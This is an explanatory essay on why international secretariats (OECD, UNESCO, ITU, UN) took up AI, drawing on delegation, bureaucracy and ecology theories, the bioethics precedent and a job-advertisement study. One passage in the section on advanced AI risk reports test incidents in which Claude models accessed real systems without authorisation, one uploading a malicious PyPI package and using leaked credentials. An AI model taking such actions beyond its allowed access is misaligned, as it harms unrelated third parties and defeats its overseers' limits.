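# How international secretariats expanded their mandates into AI

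## What is an international secretariat, and what counts as expanding its mandate?

An international secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organisation. Its economists, lawyers, engineers and administrators work for the organisation itself, not for its member governments. Since the mid-2010s, the secretariats of four organisations have taken up artificial intelligence (AI). They are the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an economic policy body in Paris; the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), also in Paris; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Geneva; and the United Nations (UN) itself, whose staff is formally called "the Secretariat".

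None of the treaties that founded the OECD, UNESCO, ITU and the UN mentions AI, but RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, now lists an AI role for each in its guide to international bodies. The OECD maintains a set of AI principles and a database of national AI policies, UNESCO has a recommendation on AI ethics, ITU holds a yearly AI summit, and the UN has a scientific panel and a dialogue among governments.

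### Members, governing bodies and staff

Member states join an organisation by treaty and pay for it. Their delegates vote in its governing bodies, usually a large assembly that meets rarely and a smaller council that meets more often. The secretariat prepares the meetings and carries out the delegates' decisions.

UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) sets out this arrangement. Every member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every two years and sets policy. An Executive Board of 58 member states supervises the work between meetings. The Director-General heads the staff for a four-year term and may serve a second. The Director-General and staff draft each new programme and its budget, the Board examines the draft and sends it to the Conference with recommendations, the Conference votes, and the staff carry out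 what it adopts.

On paper, staff answer only to the organisation. *Chapter XV* of the UN Charter, which covers the Secretariat, forbids staff to seek or take instructions from any government and commits every member state not to try to influence them. UNESCO has the same two rules. The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) contains the same ban on instructions.

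Much of what staff do needs no vote. They draft texts and proposals. The OECD's Secretary-General chairs the Council, its governing body, when it meets at the level of permanent representatives, and may put proposals to any part of the organisation. UNESCO's Director-General has a standing duty to formulate proposals and takes part in every meeting, but without a vote. Staff can also put a subject on the agenda. The UN Secretary-General, for example, may bring to the Security Council any matter that in their opinion threatens international peace. Staff also convene experts and publish studies, which is much of the daily work at organisations like the OECD. They hire people, within plans or regulations that members approve, and they raise money. UNESCO's Director-General may accept gifts directly from governments, institutions, associations and private persons, subject to the organisation's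 financial rules.

ITU's constitution gives its staff less discretion than UNESCO's does. The Plenipotentiary Conference, where all member states meet every four years, sets policy based on their proposals. It also elects five senior officials: the Secretary-General, the deputy and the directors of the three technical bureaux. UNESCO's member states appoint only the Director-General, who appoints the rest of the staff.

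None of these powers allows staff to adopt a recommendation, set the dues or bind a state, and members who dislike what a secretariat is doing can refuse to fund it. Even so, outsiders often struggle to tell whether staff or a government started an initiative. A government can ask staff to propose what it wants, or staff can persuade a friendly delegation to request what they already had in mind, and the records look much the same in both cases.

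### What the four bodies are for

OECD membership is selective. Its *Financial Statements of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (2024) describe 38 members committed to democratic government and the market economy. The other three have nearly universal membership. ITU, the oldest of them, admits companies as well as states. Digital Watch's profile of the agency, *International Telecommunication Union*, counts 194 member states and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Those with Sector Member status may take part in adopting technical recommendations, but only states vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference.

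| Body | Founding purpose | Membership | Highest decision-making body | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (convention signed 1960) | Economic growth, development and world trade | 38 states | Council of all members | Binding decisions; non-binding recommendations |
| UNESCO (1945) | Peace and security through education, science and culture | States; every UN member has the right to join | General Conference | Non-binding recommendations; conventions, which bind the states that ratify them |
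| ITU (1865) | Cooperation on telecommunications, including radio frequencies and technical standards | 194 states, plus companies, universities and others | Plenipotentiary Conference | Binding radio and telecommunication regulations; voluntary technical recommendations |
| UN (1945) | Peace and security; cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems | 193 states | General Assembly; Security Council on peace and security | Assembly recommendations, which do not bind states; binding Security Council decisions |

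Almost everything the four have produced on AI is soft law, meaning agreed principles, recommendations or standards that do not legally bind states. But soft law varies in weight. An OECD recommendation normally needs the agreement of all members, so one objector can block it, though a member that abstains exempts only itself. A UNESCO recommendation needs only a majority of the members voting, so it can pass despite objections. UNESCO's members must then submit it to their national authorities within a year and report on what they have done about it, and those reports give UNESCO a reason to keep working on the subject long after the vote.

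### Formal mandate and operational scope

An organisation's formal mandate is the set of tasks that member states have given it, in its founding treaty or in later resolutions. Its operational scope is what its staff work on, whether or not the formal mandate names it. Mandate expansion, which critics call mission creep, is the growth of either into a new subject.

At the UN, for example, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy housed a temporary body that advised the Secretary-General on AI and published its final report in September 2024. The General Assembly later passed a resolution creating a permanent scientific panel on AI and, as RTR recounts, appointed its 40 members in February 2026 on the Secretary-General's recommendation. The advisory body widened the Secretariat's operational scope, while the resolution widened the UN's formal mandate because states had now voted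 for a standing task.

Nobody had to amend the Charter for this, and amendment is slow. Changing UNESCO's basic aims, for instance, requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of the member states. It is much easier to expand a mandate through resolutions and everyday practice.

Most of the founding purposes are also broad enough that a lawyer could argue they cover AI. OECD members undertook in 1960 to encourage research and develop their scientific and technological resources. The United Nations Charter commits its members to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. ITU's purposes are narrower, and nearly all of them concern telecommunications, but one is to promote a broader approach to telecommunications in the global information economy.

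For this reason, complaints of mission creep are more often about priorities and money than about a breach of an organisation's charter. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board*, an account of the Board's 222nd session, describes member states pressing the organisation to concentrate on its core mandate of education, science, culture and communication while withdrawals squeezed its budget. That demand leaves open whether AI belongs in the core, since a defender of UNESCO's AI work could classify it as science, education or both.

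Not all work involving AI expands a mandate. A secretariat that uses a language model to translate its documents has a new tool but still works on the same subject. ITU engineers who write standards for machine learning in telephone networks are still doing something close to ITU's traditional work. Standards for AI in digital health or autonomous driving, which Digital Watch also finds in ITU's programme, are further from that work. There is no agreed point at which applying an existing mandate to AI becomes expanding it.

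### Dues and earmarked money

Regular dues, or assessed contributions, are what members owe each year to finance the budget that governing bodies approve. Earmarked funding is voluntary money that a donor restricts to a named purpose. The distinction matters for mandates because one ministry or foundation can use earmarked money to pay for new work that the full membership has never put into the regular budget.

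Voluntary money is now nearly as large as dues at the OECD. In 2023 the organisation took in €329.8 million in assessed contributions and €303.7 million in voluntary ones, by its own OECD accounts. The voluntary part had grown by 13% in a year and the assessed part by less than 3%. (Donors do not earmark every voluntary contribution, so €303.7 million is a ceiling for earmarked money, not a measure of it.)

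The OECD also runs programmes that only some members want, called Part II programmes, and the participants share the cost. In 2024 these were worth €122.1 million, on top of the €229.9 million Part I budget, which all members pay into. Outsiders can also pay to take part in some work. The OECD fee schedule lists a charge of €20,500 for Associates in its AI partnership. This is tiny compared with the budget, but it is income tied to AI that does not come from members' dues.

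UNESCO's dues are less secure. IOC-UNESCO, the organisation's oceanographic commission, had to prepare two versions of its 2026–2027 programme. One assumed a ceiling of $610 million for UNESCO as a whole, and the other assumed a spending plan of $534.6 million in case the states that are leaving do not pay their 2026 dues. Under UNESCO's constitution, a state that withdraws must still pay what it already owes, but UNESCO evidently could not count on the money. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2026), an oversight body for the UN system, found that voluntary contributions had become central to keeping UNESCO running.

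The UN has also been cutting its budget. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves $3.45 Billion UN Regular Budget For 2026* (2025). The budget largely followed the Secretary-General's proposal to cut resources by 15% and staffing by nearly 19%. ITU is funded differently, with each member state announcing the class of contribution it will pay.

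These totals cover whole organisations, so they do not show who pays for the AI work. But UNESCO and the UN Secretariat have been expanding their AI work while their regular budgets are shrinking or in doubt.

### Advanced AI risk

Much of the four bodies' work on AI is ordinary public policy on schools, jobs, privacy, technical standards and access for poorer countries. Advanced AI risk is a narrower subject, the danger of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

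A report from September 2026 offers a partial illustration of the accident and control side. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In each test a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target in a fictional scenario. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, had left the connection open.

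The worst case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. It registered an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic learned of all this only afterwards. A search of roughly 141,000 test records found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which had happened in January and came to light in August.

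This might need cooperation between states because software on PyPI reaches users all over the world, so a mistake in one company's test can do damage in a country whose government has no authority over that company. Testing by governments can also have effects across borders. In August the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, an episode that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes. Governments that want early warning of such events need a way to get it from one another and from foreign companies. Cooperation could also matter for the pace of development, since a country or company that slows down alone to give safety research time to catch up may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic itself supports what it calls a "coordinated, verifiable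 approach to pacing frontier AI development".

The incidents are only modest evidence for an international regime, though. The models stuck to the exercises they had been given and did not try to hide what they did. Anthropic believes that none of it would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and fixing that requires no treaty. The argument for cooperation rests more on a forecast of what more capable systems might do with the same tendencies, or in the hands of people who mean harm.

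The need for cooperation does not make these secretariats the right bodies to organise it. None of the four founding treaties empowers staff to inspect an AI developer or stop the release of a model. Staff can draft documents, convene meetings, and collect and publish information. This work may bring rival governments closer to an agreement, or it may lead them to hold more meetings instead of reaching one.

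So we need to find out whether the staff or the governments that pay them drove the expansion into AI, and how it has affected cooperation between states on advanced AI risk.

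## Why would a secretariat take up a subject it was not created for?

Until the late 1980s, most scholars of international relations would have said that a secretariat took up a new subject because its member states wanted it to. They saw international organisations as instruments of the governments that had created them. According to Littoz-Monnet's *International bureaucracies' competence creep into bioethics* (2017), that view lost ground in the 1990s, when it became clear that organisations did not always keep to their legal mandates. Researchers have since given staff a larger role in their explanations, but they disagree about what staff want and what allows them to get it.

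### Loose control

Hawkins, Lake and colleagues apply principal-agent theory to international organisations in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006). Economists developed this theory for relationships in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), as a lawyer does for a client. The principal grants the agent authority for a limited time or purpose and can take it back. In this case, the member states are the principals and the secretariat is their agent.

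An agent may do things its principal does not want, which is known as slack. It may put in too little effort (shirking) or shift policy towards its own preferences (slippage). Principals try to prevent both by screening the people they appoint, monitoring their work and punishing them if necessary. Autonomy is whatever room for independent action the agent still has despite these controls. Discretion is the freedom a principal deliberately grants by setting a goal and leaving the means open. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, for example, had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members pressed them constantly for particular results.

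On this theory, mandate expansion counts as slippage only if the members do not want it. Slippage should happen where staff and members disagree and the controls are weak, and stop once members notice and are willing to go to the trouble of enforcing their wishes. Hawkins and colleagues also expect states to delegate less when they disagree among themselves or when an organisation's voting rules do not match the distribution of power. By that reasoning, the United States should be more willing to entrust AI to the OECD, where it can block a recommendation, than to UNESCO, where a majority can outvote it.

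A company or foundation that pays for a project is not a principal in this sense, because it never granted the secretariat its authority. Hawkins and colleagues treat such outsiders as third parties, who may lobby the member states or go directly to the staff. So an expansion that no government ordered may not have been the staff's idea either.

The theory is better at explaining when staff can expand their mandate than why they would want to. Barnett and Finnemore had already pointed out this difficulty in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999). A lawyer has interests of their own before taking on a client, but states create an international organisation and write its mission, so it is hard to predict what its staff will want that the states do not. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the theory assumes no particular preferences, and they leave researchers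 to specify them in each application.

### The authority of experts and rules

Barnett and Finnemore look for the motive in bureaucracy itself. They draw on the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that modern people obey officials largely because officials apply impersonal rules. International staff have this kind of authority, and they also gain authority from specialist knowledge that governments often lack. The World Bank, for instance, had an influence on development policy far out of proportion to its share of aid money, because it employed so many of the leading experts. Both kinds of authority depend on staff appearing neutral and technical.

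Staff use this authority to sort people and problems into categories, to settle what words mean and to spread models of good policy. Each can create more work for them. After the Cold War, UN officials and others argued that "security" should cover threats to individuals as well as attacks on states. Once governments accepted the wider meaning, human rights abuses and environmental disasters became grounds for international action. Reforms can also create more work by requiring further reforms. International organisations that set out to train a country's police find that the police need courts, the courts need lawyers, and the lawyers need a code of law.

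Staff may expand their work simply because they believe in it and keep finding that it depends on other subjects. They may do this without seeking the money or turf that a simpler economic theory of bureaucracy assumes they want. Barnett and Finnemore point out that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed enlarging their own organisations.

The same habits can lead staff to defeat their own stated purposes, which Barnett and Finnemore call pathologies. They list five:

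- Rules and tools become ends in themselves. UN missions held elections in war-torn countries even where officials suspected that it was too early, because an election had come to mean success.
- Staff apply one formula everywhere. In the Asian financial crises of the 1990s, the International Monetary Fund prescribed roughly the austerity it had used in Latin America and, by its own later admission, made matters worse.
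- Exceptions to a rule slowly turn into the rule, as happened when the UN refugee agency grew readier to send refugees home.
- Staff with the same training stop hearing outsiders. One critic found that a World Bank description of Lesotho bore little resemblance to the country but presented exactly the problems that the Bank knew how to solve.
- Departments with different outlooks pull against each other. In Bosnia, the UN's commitment to neutrality clashed with its duty to protect civilians.

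These are tendencies, and they grow stronger when an organisation has a vague mission and little feedback on its results. The theory implies that the staff of a secretariat that takes up AI will describe the technology in their own profession's terms and offer the instruments they already have. Economists will want indicators and engineers will want standards, whether or not the problem most needs them.

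### Staff who design new organisations

A secretariat can also expand by helping to create another body. In *The Making of Global Governance* (2014), Johnson recorded who had helped design each of 180 randomly sampled intergovernmental organisations. Before 1945, states designed them alone. From the 1950s onwards, staff of existing organisations helped design between 55% and 80% of the new bodies in each period, and about 65% of the organisations that exist today.

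These percentages include very different degrees of influence. OECD staff negotiated over the design of the International Energy Agency because states had invited them to. Officials from six UN organisations launched UNAIDS, the joint programme on HIV, more or less by themselves, and governments only approved the result. Other staff just supplied information or hosted a conference. Johnson notes that states had some part in every sampled case, even if they only gave formal approval.

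Johnson's main case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an obvious precedent for a scientific panel on AI. In 1985 staff of the UN Environment Programme set out to create an international institution on climate change. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other states opposed it. By 1987 the Reagan administration was proposing one itself, and other governments quickly agreed. Yet the United States found the panel hard to control. Two UN bodies provide part of the panel's funding, so withholding American money has less effect. In 2002 the Bush administration refused to renominate the panel's American chair and campaigned for an Indian economist, who won the post and promptly criticised American environmental policy.

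Johnson explains such outcomes by agenda-setting. Staff organise conferences, which force governments to discuss a subject, and circulate designs for new bodies, which governments must either accept or answer with an alternative. Staff do best when their own organisation already has some independence and when they have allies, such as campaign groups that can pressure governments at home. They use the opportunity to protect the new body from interference. *Are states losing control to IOs?* (Busby 2015), a review of Johnson's book, describes this protection as covering votes, money and oversight. Duck of Minerva's *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, a short statement of the findings, adds that bodies designed with staff involvement are less likely to give states a veto.

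*International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) reports that staff have won a say over the design of new organisations even while openly opposing what states preferred. Delegation theory has trouble explaining this, because it would predict that governments give less freedom to staff who disagree with them.

Johnson's theory has two limits that matter for AI. Governments keep control of subjects that touch on their security or survival, and a small group of capable and united states can do without the staff's help. The IMF and Interpol both had relevant expertise when a few rich democracies founded the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in the late 1980s, but their staff had essentially no role in the negotiations. If governments come to see advanced AI as a matter of national security, Johnson's theory suggests that they will handle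 the most serious risks themselves and leave ethics, skills and statistics to the secretariats.

### Competition for a niche

The explanations so far cover one organisation at a time. *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance* (Abbott, Green and Keohane, 2016) looks at whole populations of organisations, using a theory that sociologists first applied to businesses such as banks and restaurants. Organisations of the same type need the same resources, including money, members, legitimacy and access to decision-makers. The conditions that can support a type of organisation make up its niche. While a niche is nearly empty, the number of organisations in it grows fast. As the niche fills, the organisations compete harder, and their number levels off and often falls.

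Abbott, Green and Keohane wanted to explain why private bodies that regulate across borders, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, had multiplied while intergovernmental organisations had not. Private bodies are easy to set up and can move into an empty niche, whereas intergovernmental organisations are hard to create and work in fields already crowded with others of their kind. An earlier version of their paper, *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, estimates that states formed about 20% fewer intergovernmental organisations in the early years of this century.

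Taken strictly, this theory wrongly predicts that AI would produce new organisations rather than new departments in old ones. It holds that most organisations are too set in their ways to adapt, so change comes mainly from new organisations replacing old ones. Abbott and colleagues therefore add that organisations can also choose strategies. In another version of the argument, Abbott, Green and Keohane describe intergovernmental organisations as protecting their turf and expanding to fill whatever regulatory space is available. On this view, a secretariat enters AI early because the subject is attracting money and attention and a rival will otherwise take it. The theory also predicts that several secretariats will enter at about the same time and then begin to get in each other's way. Downie (2021), who applied the theory to energy organisations, expected similar bodies to compete mainly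 over material resources.

A secretariat that lacks the money or authority to fill a niche alone can recruit others. Kenneth Abbott and a different group of co-authors call this orchestration, which means steering others through voluntary intermediaries. The secretariat might offer universities, professional bodies or companies a title, a platform or useful information, and they in turn influence the people it wants to reach. It gives the intermediaries no orders, and they can leave. Orchestration appeals to staff whose organisation can issue only soft law, and it lets them do more without a vote on the formal mandate.

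### How UNESCO and the WHO moved into bioethics

Littoz-Monnet's studies of bioethics trace one expansion in detail and show how these mechanisms might work together. Bioethics covers moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as those about genetic testing and cloning. It was an unlikely field for international staff because its disputes are moral, voters and churches care about them, and, according to Littoz-Monnet in the Graduate Institute's *International Bureaucracy in Bioethics* (2020), no UN agency had a mandate for it. UNESCO and the World Health Organization (WHO) both took it up anyway.

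UNESCO acted first. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American researchers were mapping the human genome and there were attempts to patent parts of it. Federico Mayor, UNESCO's Director-General and a biochemist, feared that the genome would become a commercial product and wanted an international text to protect it. UNESCO had no specialists who could draft one, so in 1993 it set up the International Bioethics Committee, a group of 36 outside experts, and asked them how such a text might be written. Member states adopted the resulting Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in 1997.

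UNESCO had no committee of government representatives on bioethics until around 1998. By then it already had an ethics programme, an office to run it, a committee of experts and a declaration. The next Director-General, Koïchiro Matsuura, made the ethics of science one of UNESCO's five priorities, and UNESCO then adopted two more declarations, on genetic data in 2003 and on bioethics in general in 2005.

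Littoz-Monnet identifies three tactics that allow staff to do this without attracting much opposition.

Naturalisation means presenting new work as if it followed automatically from the nature of the problem or the organisation's existing duties, rather than as a move into a new field. The argument at UNESCO was roughly that its constitution commits it to furthering human rights and genetic research can affect human dignity and rights, so it already has a duty to deal with the ethics of that research. This is an example of framing, or describing a new subject so that it appears to fall under an existing mandate. Staff of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) similarly argued that ethical considerations were inherent in its programmes.

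Technicalisation makes a political choice look like a technical one. Staff can do this through their choice of words, by dividing a controversial subject into small parts, or by keeping the drafting away from political bodies. The WHO mostly divided the subject, issuing guidance on particular matters such as organ transplants and the care of tuberculosis patients but no general statement about the ethics of medicine. UNESCO did write general statements but gave the drafting to its experts. Michèle Jean, a former president of the committee, told Littoz-Monnet that this gave "an independent, depoliticized reading of the issue".

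Expertisation means using outside specialists to justify the organisation's involvement. An organisation can appoint a prominent committee, as UNESCO did, or form partnerships with universities, as the WHO did. UNESCO's committee included several Nobel laureates. Most members were scientists and doctors, some were lawyers, and very few were ethicists, so much of the committee's authority on moral questions came from achievements in other fields.

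Besides lending prestige, the experts drafted all three declarations and consulted the people affected, which UNESCO's own staff could not have done alone. They were independent in name, but the Director-General chose them from candidates nominated by states and prepared their meeting agendas with the committee's officers. Littoz-Monnet concludes that the committee worked as part of the bureaucracy. UNESCO acquired the expertise after deciding to enter the field, so its initial lack of expertise did not keep it out.

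Experts also gave the secretariats supporters in member countries. From 2005 UNESCO helped governments set up national bioethics committees, which then had reasons to use UNESCO's declarations and value its help. At the time of Littoz-Monnet's study, 14 such committees existed because of the programme. The WHO ran the office for a regular world meeting of national ethics committees and built a network of university centres. A centre could join only if it had worked with the WHO for at least two years and submitted a work plan in line with the WHO's priorities. The head of the Zurich centre said the WHO could not function without the centres' specialised knowledge. The network fits the description of orchestration well, because the WHO's ethics unit was small and the universities took part by choice.

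Littoz-Monnet concludes that an organisation's mandate, resources and expertise do not fix in advance where it can expand, because staff can build all three as they go. The evidence is detailed, but it comes largely from officials and experts who took part and had reason to present their work as important and well founded, and the case was chosen because the expansion succeeded. Not every step began with staff. The American and French national committees, for example, initiated the world meeting of ethics committees in 1996, and the WHO became its organiser only later.

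### When states are deadlocked

The explanation applies only when states are not already deadlocked on the subject. In the early 1990s, most governments had little interest in international standards for bioethics, so staff and experts could work out a proposal before governments had taken fixed positions.

Human cloning shows what can happen when a new subject is left to governments instead of a secretariat. In 2001, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. Some states would accept a ban only if it also covered cloning embryos for research, which others wanted to permit. After four years the Assembly settled for an ambiguous declaration, with 84 states in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining.

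In 2008 Matsuura asked UNESCO's expert committee to look into a binding convention on human cloning. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings that followed, describes them in *The global governance of human cloning* (2017). The experts first recommended a convention, then changed their minds in 2009 after governments gave the idea a mixed reception. In 2010 they reversed themselves again and recommended a convention or a moratorium. The American delegation asked why the idea had returned, and Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. By 2011 the experts were divided, and UNESCO dropped the matter without a decision. When it returned to the subject in 2014, there was more agreement on a ban but no practical progress.

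The comparison is useful because UNESCO used the same committee and methods as before. It is an imperfect test, however, because governments had more reason to resist a binding convention than a declaration, whatever the state of the debate.

Even the declarations that UNESCO did secure have drawn criticism. According to Langlois, governments negotiating the 2005 declaration left it vague about the beginning and end of life and about how to assess risk, and they removed sex selection, gene therapy and stem cell research because they could not agree on them. Academic bioethicists questioned how expert and representative UNESCO's committee was, and many paid little attention to its work. Other critics have noted that nobody can enforce a declaration. One scholar whom Langlois cites replies that a declaration can rely on moral persuasion and is addressed to every state, while a convention binds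 only the states that join.

The omissions also weaken part of Littoz-Monnet's argument. Experts may have kept politics out of the drafting, but politics returned when governments had to approve the text and kept the hardest questions out of it. The document still gave UNESCO's staff a lasting role in bioethics.

### Do states want the expansion anyway?

A sceptic can accept the bioethics story and still doubt that UNESCO's staff were acting independently. Member states elected the Director-General, approved the budgets and adopted the declarations, so they could have stopped the work if they had disliked it. Perhaps staff appear to lead only because they do the visible work, while doing what governments want or at least do not mind.

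Barnett and Finnemore discuss a version of this objection, that international organisations mostly promote ideas that strong states favour. They accept that this is sometimes true but object to treating it as settled, because researchers who assume that staff have no independence have no reason to look for any. Robert Keohane suggested to them that organisations often adopt a policy because they are weak and governments have ruled out the better options. Bayerlein, Knill and Steinebach, in *A Matter of Style?*, ask whether international administrations are "illusory giants", after a character in a German children's book who looks enormous from far away but is ordinary-sized up close.

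The best reply is that states can approve a proposal without having directed staff to make it. Johnson (2013) gives an example from the origins of the World Food Programme. FAO staff proposed such a body in 1946, and the United States and Britain firmly refused. Fourteen years later the staff proposed it again, and this time the United States embraced it. American consent was necessary and determined when the programme could begin, but the United States had not thought of the idea or kept it alive. An account that mentioned only the vote in favour would miss that the proposal came from the staff.

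A government may also consent for reasons other than wanting the work. It may decide that a small programme is not worth a quarrel, or its delegates may not have noticed the programme. By the time they do, the programme may have partners and supporters at home who would complain if it ended.

The reply is incomplete because it covers who started a programme but not who could have stopped it. A government that can end a programme at will has power over the staff even if it says nothing, and staff who know this will avoid provoking it. The FAO's staff had their own idea in 1946 but no food programme until a powerful member agreed.

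### The initiative test

Telling staff initiative from state direction therefore requires evidence about the order of events and about what each side wanted at the time. The initiative test asks four questions of any expansion:

1. Did staff act before a governing body asked them to?
2. Did money follow the activity or precede it?
3. Did staff go beyond what a powerful member wanted?
4. Did staff write the text that later authorised them?

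If staff published work, held meetings or hired people on a subject before any resolution called for it, they did not need a formal instruction to begin. But a minister may have asked them informally, or they may have expected a powerful member to want the work soon. A resolution that came first shows only that the members gave permission, since staff may have prompted it. In the bioethics case, even the French government's interest seems to have followed a suggestion from UNESCO officials.

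Funding that arrives after the work has started suggests that staff began with what they had and then found someone to pay for more. Funding that comes first, particularly if it is earmarked, suggests that the donor had a say in what the work would be. Dates can mislead, because staff may have spent a year asking for a grant before the donor announced it. The type of donor also matters. A grant from a ministry may be a form of state direction. A grant from a foundation or company is not, but it does not make the project purely the staff's own either. Funding that continues when budgets are tight is better evidence of how well established a programme is than of who began it. According to Langlois, UNESCO largely protected its bioethics programme's budget after the United States stopped paying its dues in 2011, although the organisation lost 22% of its overall operational budget.

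Conflict with a powerful member is the strongest evidence that staff acted independently, because staff who risk a quarrel with a major funder are unlikely to be carrying out its wishes. In 1985, for example, the UN Environment Programme's staff pursued a climate body that both superpowers opposed. They might still have been acting for another government, so the positions of all the larger members matter. Staff can also lose such conflicts, as UNESCO's attempt at a cloning convention shows. A lack of conflict is the least informative, because staff and governments may have agreed, governments may have given the orders, or staff may have changed their proposals beforehand to suit the most powerful members and avoid losing votes.

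Staff who draft a resolution or recommendation can include a task for themselves, such as monitoring how states carry it out, and later cite that task as their mandate. UNESCO's expert committee drafted all three bioethics declarations, and UNESCO then used the national bioethics committees to put them into practice. But member states employ secretariats partly to draft such texts, so staff authorship alone is little proof that the staff were seeking a new role. Comparing the first draft with the adopted version provides better evidence. If a clause giving the staff new work was in their draft and survived the negotiations unchanged, it was probably their idea. If governments added the clause, they wanted the staff to have the job. If governments cut other parts of the draft heavily, as they did with the 2005 declaration, they were reading it closely, which makes it harder to argue that they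 overlooked the staff's new role.

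## Do hiring records show organisations moving into AI?

The initiative test examines one organisation at a time. Job advertisements make it possible to look for patterns across many, because most organisations publish them. For *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Qi Liu, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, gathered 630,500 advertisements that 234 organisations published between 2007 and 2024 to study which organisations moved into climate change and AI. The paper has won two prizes from the Midwest Political Science Association and was still under review in April 2026, according to Liu's CV.

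### Staff who follow the most powerful member

Liu's argument falls between theories that stress control by states and those that stress the independence of staff. Liu argues that senior officials start new work on their own initiative but choose subjects that interest their organisation's most powerful member. They want secure jobs, promotion and a part in work that matters, all of which depend on that member's attention and money. Liu therefore expects staff to expand into a new subject when the member takes it up, stay where they are when it is indifferent, and retreat when it loses interest.

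The argument draws partly on 14 interviews with people, half of them in senior posts, who had experience of 11 organisations. A former senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) told Liu that the Fund had moved into climate and health because its leaders "always need to be relevant". At the Caribbean Development Bank, many members and the staff wanted more projects with the private sector, but Canada was not interested and the idea made little progress. Canada cared about gender, and the bank did more work on it.

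Staff sometimes go further than powerful member states like. Interviewees said that the United States had repeatedly warned the International Labour Organization against climate work unrelated to labour. In 2023 an American Treasury official publicly told the IMF to concentrate on macroeconomics, although the Biden administration supported cooperation on climate. Liu interprets these complaints as marking the limit of what powerful members will tolerate. But they also make the theory harder to disprove, because staff can be said to have followed a government's priorities if it welcomes an expansion, and to have followed them too eagerly if it objects.

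The interviews also relate only loosely to this subject. None of the interviewees is listed as having worked for the OECD, UNESCO or ITU, and only one for the UN. The remarks Liu quotes are about climate, health, gender and lending, not AI.

### Turning advertisements into a measure

Job advertisements are useful because they track the work an organisation actually does. UNESCO's formal responsibility for education has not changed since its founding, but education has made up a declining share of the work it advertises. Organisations also have less reason to embellish a job advertisement than a report to governments. Personnel officers told Liu that a misleading advertisement attracts the wrong candidates, which is expensive. Governments usually approve the budget and the number of posts but give little attention to how managers describe each job.

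Liu labelled 3,106 advertisements by hand and used them to train the language model RoBERTa, which sorted the rest into 27 categories. A job can belong to several categories, and one that covers agriculture, development and trade counts as a third of a job in each. The share of an organisation's attention that goes to each subject is the average of these fractions over all the jobs it advertises in a quarter, leaving out purely administrative work. The shares add up to 100%, so a subject can gain share simply because the organisation has stopped hiring for something else.

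The model was very accurate overall but weakest on AI. In a test on advertisements it had not seen, every job it labelled as AI was about AI, though it missed about a quarter of the AI jobs. Liu used the hand-labelled advertisements to correct the final estimates for such errors.

Job advertisements don't capture all work on AI. They miss an economist who switches from trade to AI without changing posts, and an expert whom a government lends to a secretariat. Coverage is also very uneven across organisations. The UN accounts for 36% of all the advertisements and UNESCO for about 1%, or 7,110. The OECD and ITU are both outside the 30 largest advertisers, so neither contributed more than 1,114 over the whole period.

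### Comparing organisations before and after ChatGPT

Liu's main method is difference-in-differences. Suppose that a regional bank devoted 4% of its advertised work to digital subjects before a new technology appeared and 12% afterwards, a rise of 8 percentage points. Suppose also that a fisheries commission, which had no use for the technology, went from 1% to 3% over the same period because organisations of every kind were hiring more computer specialists. The commission's rise of 2 points is an estimate of how much the bank's share would have risen without the technology. Subtracting it from the bank's 8 points leaves 6 points as the effect of the technology.

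This comparison works only if the bank and the commission would have changed by the same amount without the shock. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two moved in parallel beforehand. Liu checked the four quarters before the shock and found that the assumption generally held.

The shock in this case is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which turned AI into an immediate concern for governments around the world. Liu treats the largest economy among an organisation's members as its lead state. A lead state counts as having prioritised AI if it mentioned the subject more in its speeches to the UN General Assembly after the release. This produces three groups:

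- 48 organisations whose lead state prioritised AI.
- 73 organisations whose lead state did not.
- 24 organisations whose work is remote from AI, such as the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources, which serve as the comparison.

In the first group, which includes the European Investment Bank and the European Banking Authority, the share of advertised work on telecommunications and AI rose by about 23.7 percentage points more than in the comparison group. This is equivalent to nearly a quarter of new jobs moving entirely into these subjects. Organisations whose lead state had not prioritised AI showed no significant change.

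Two further findings fit the theory. Within the first group, the effect was stronger where the lead state's economy was much larger than those of the next-largest members. The result also held when Liu excluded the European Commission, which has formal duties on AI, so direct orders to that one body do not explain it.

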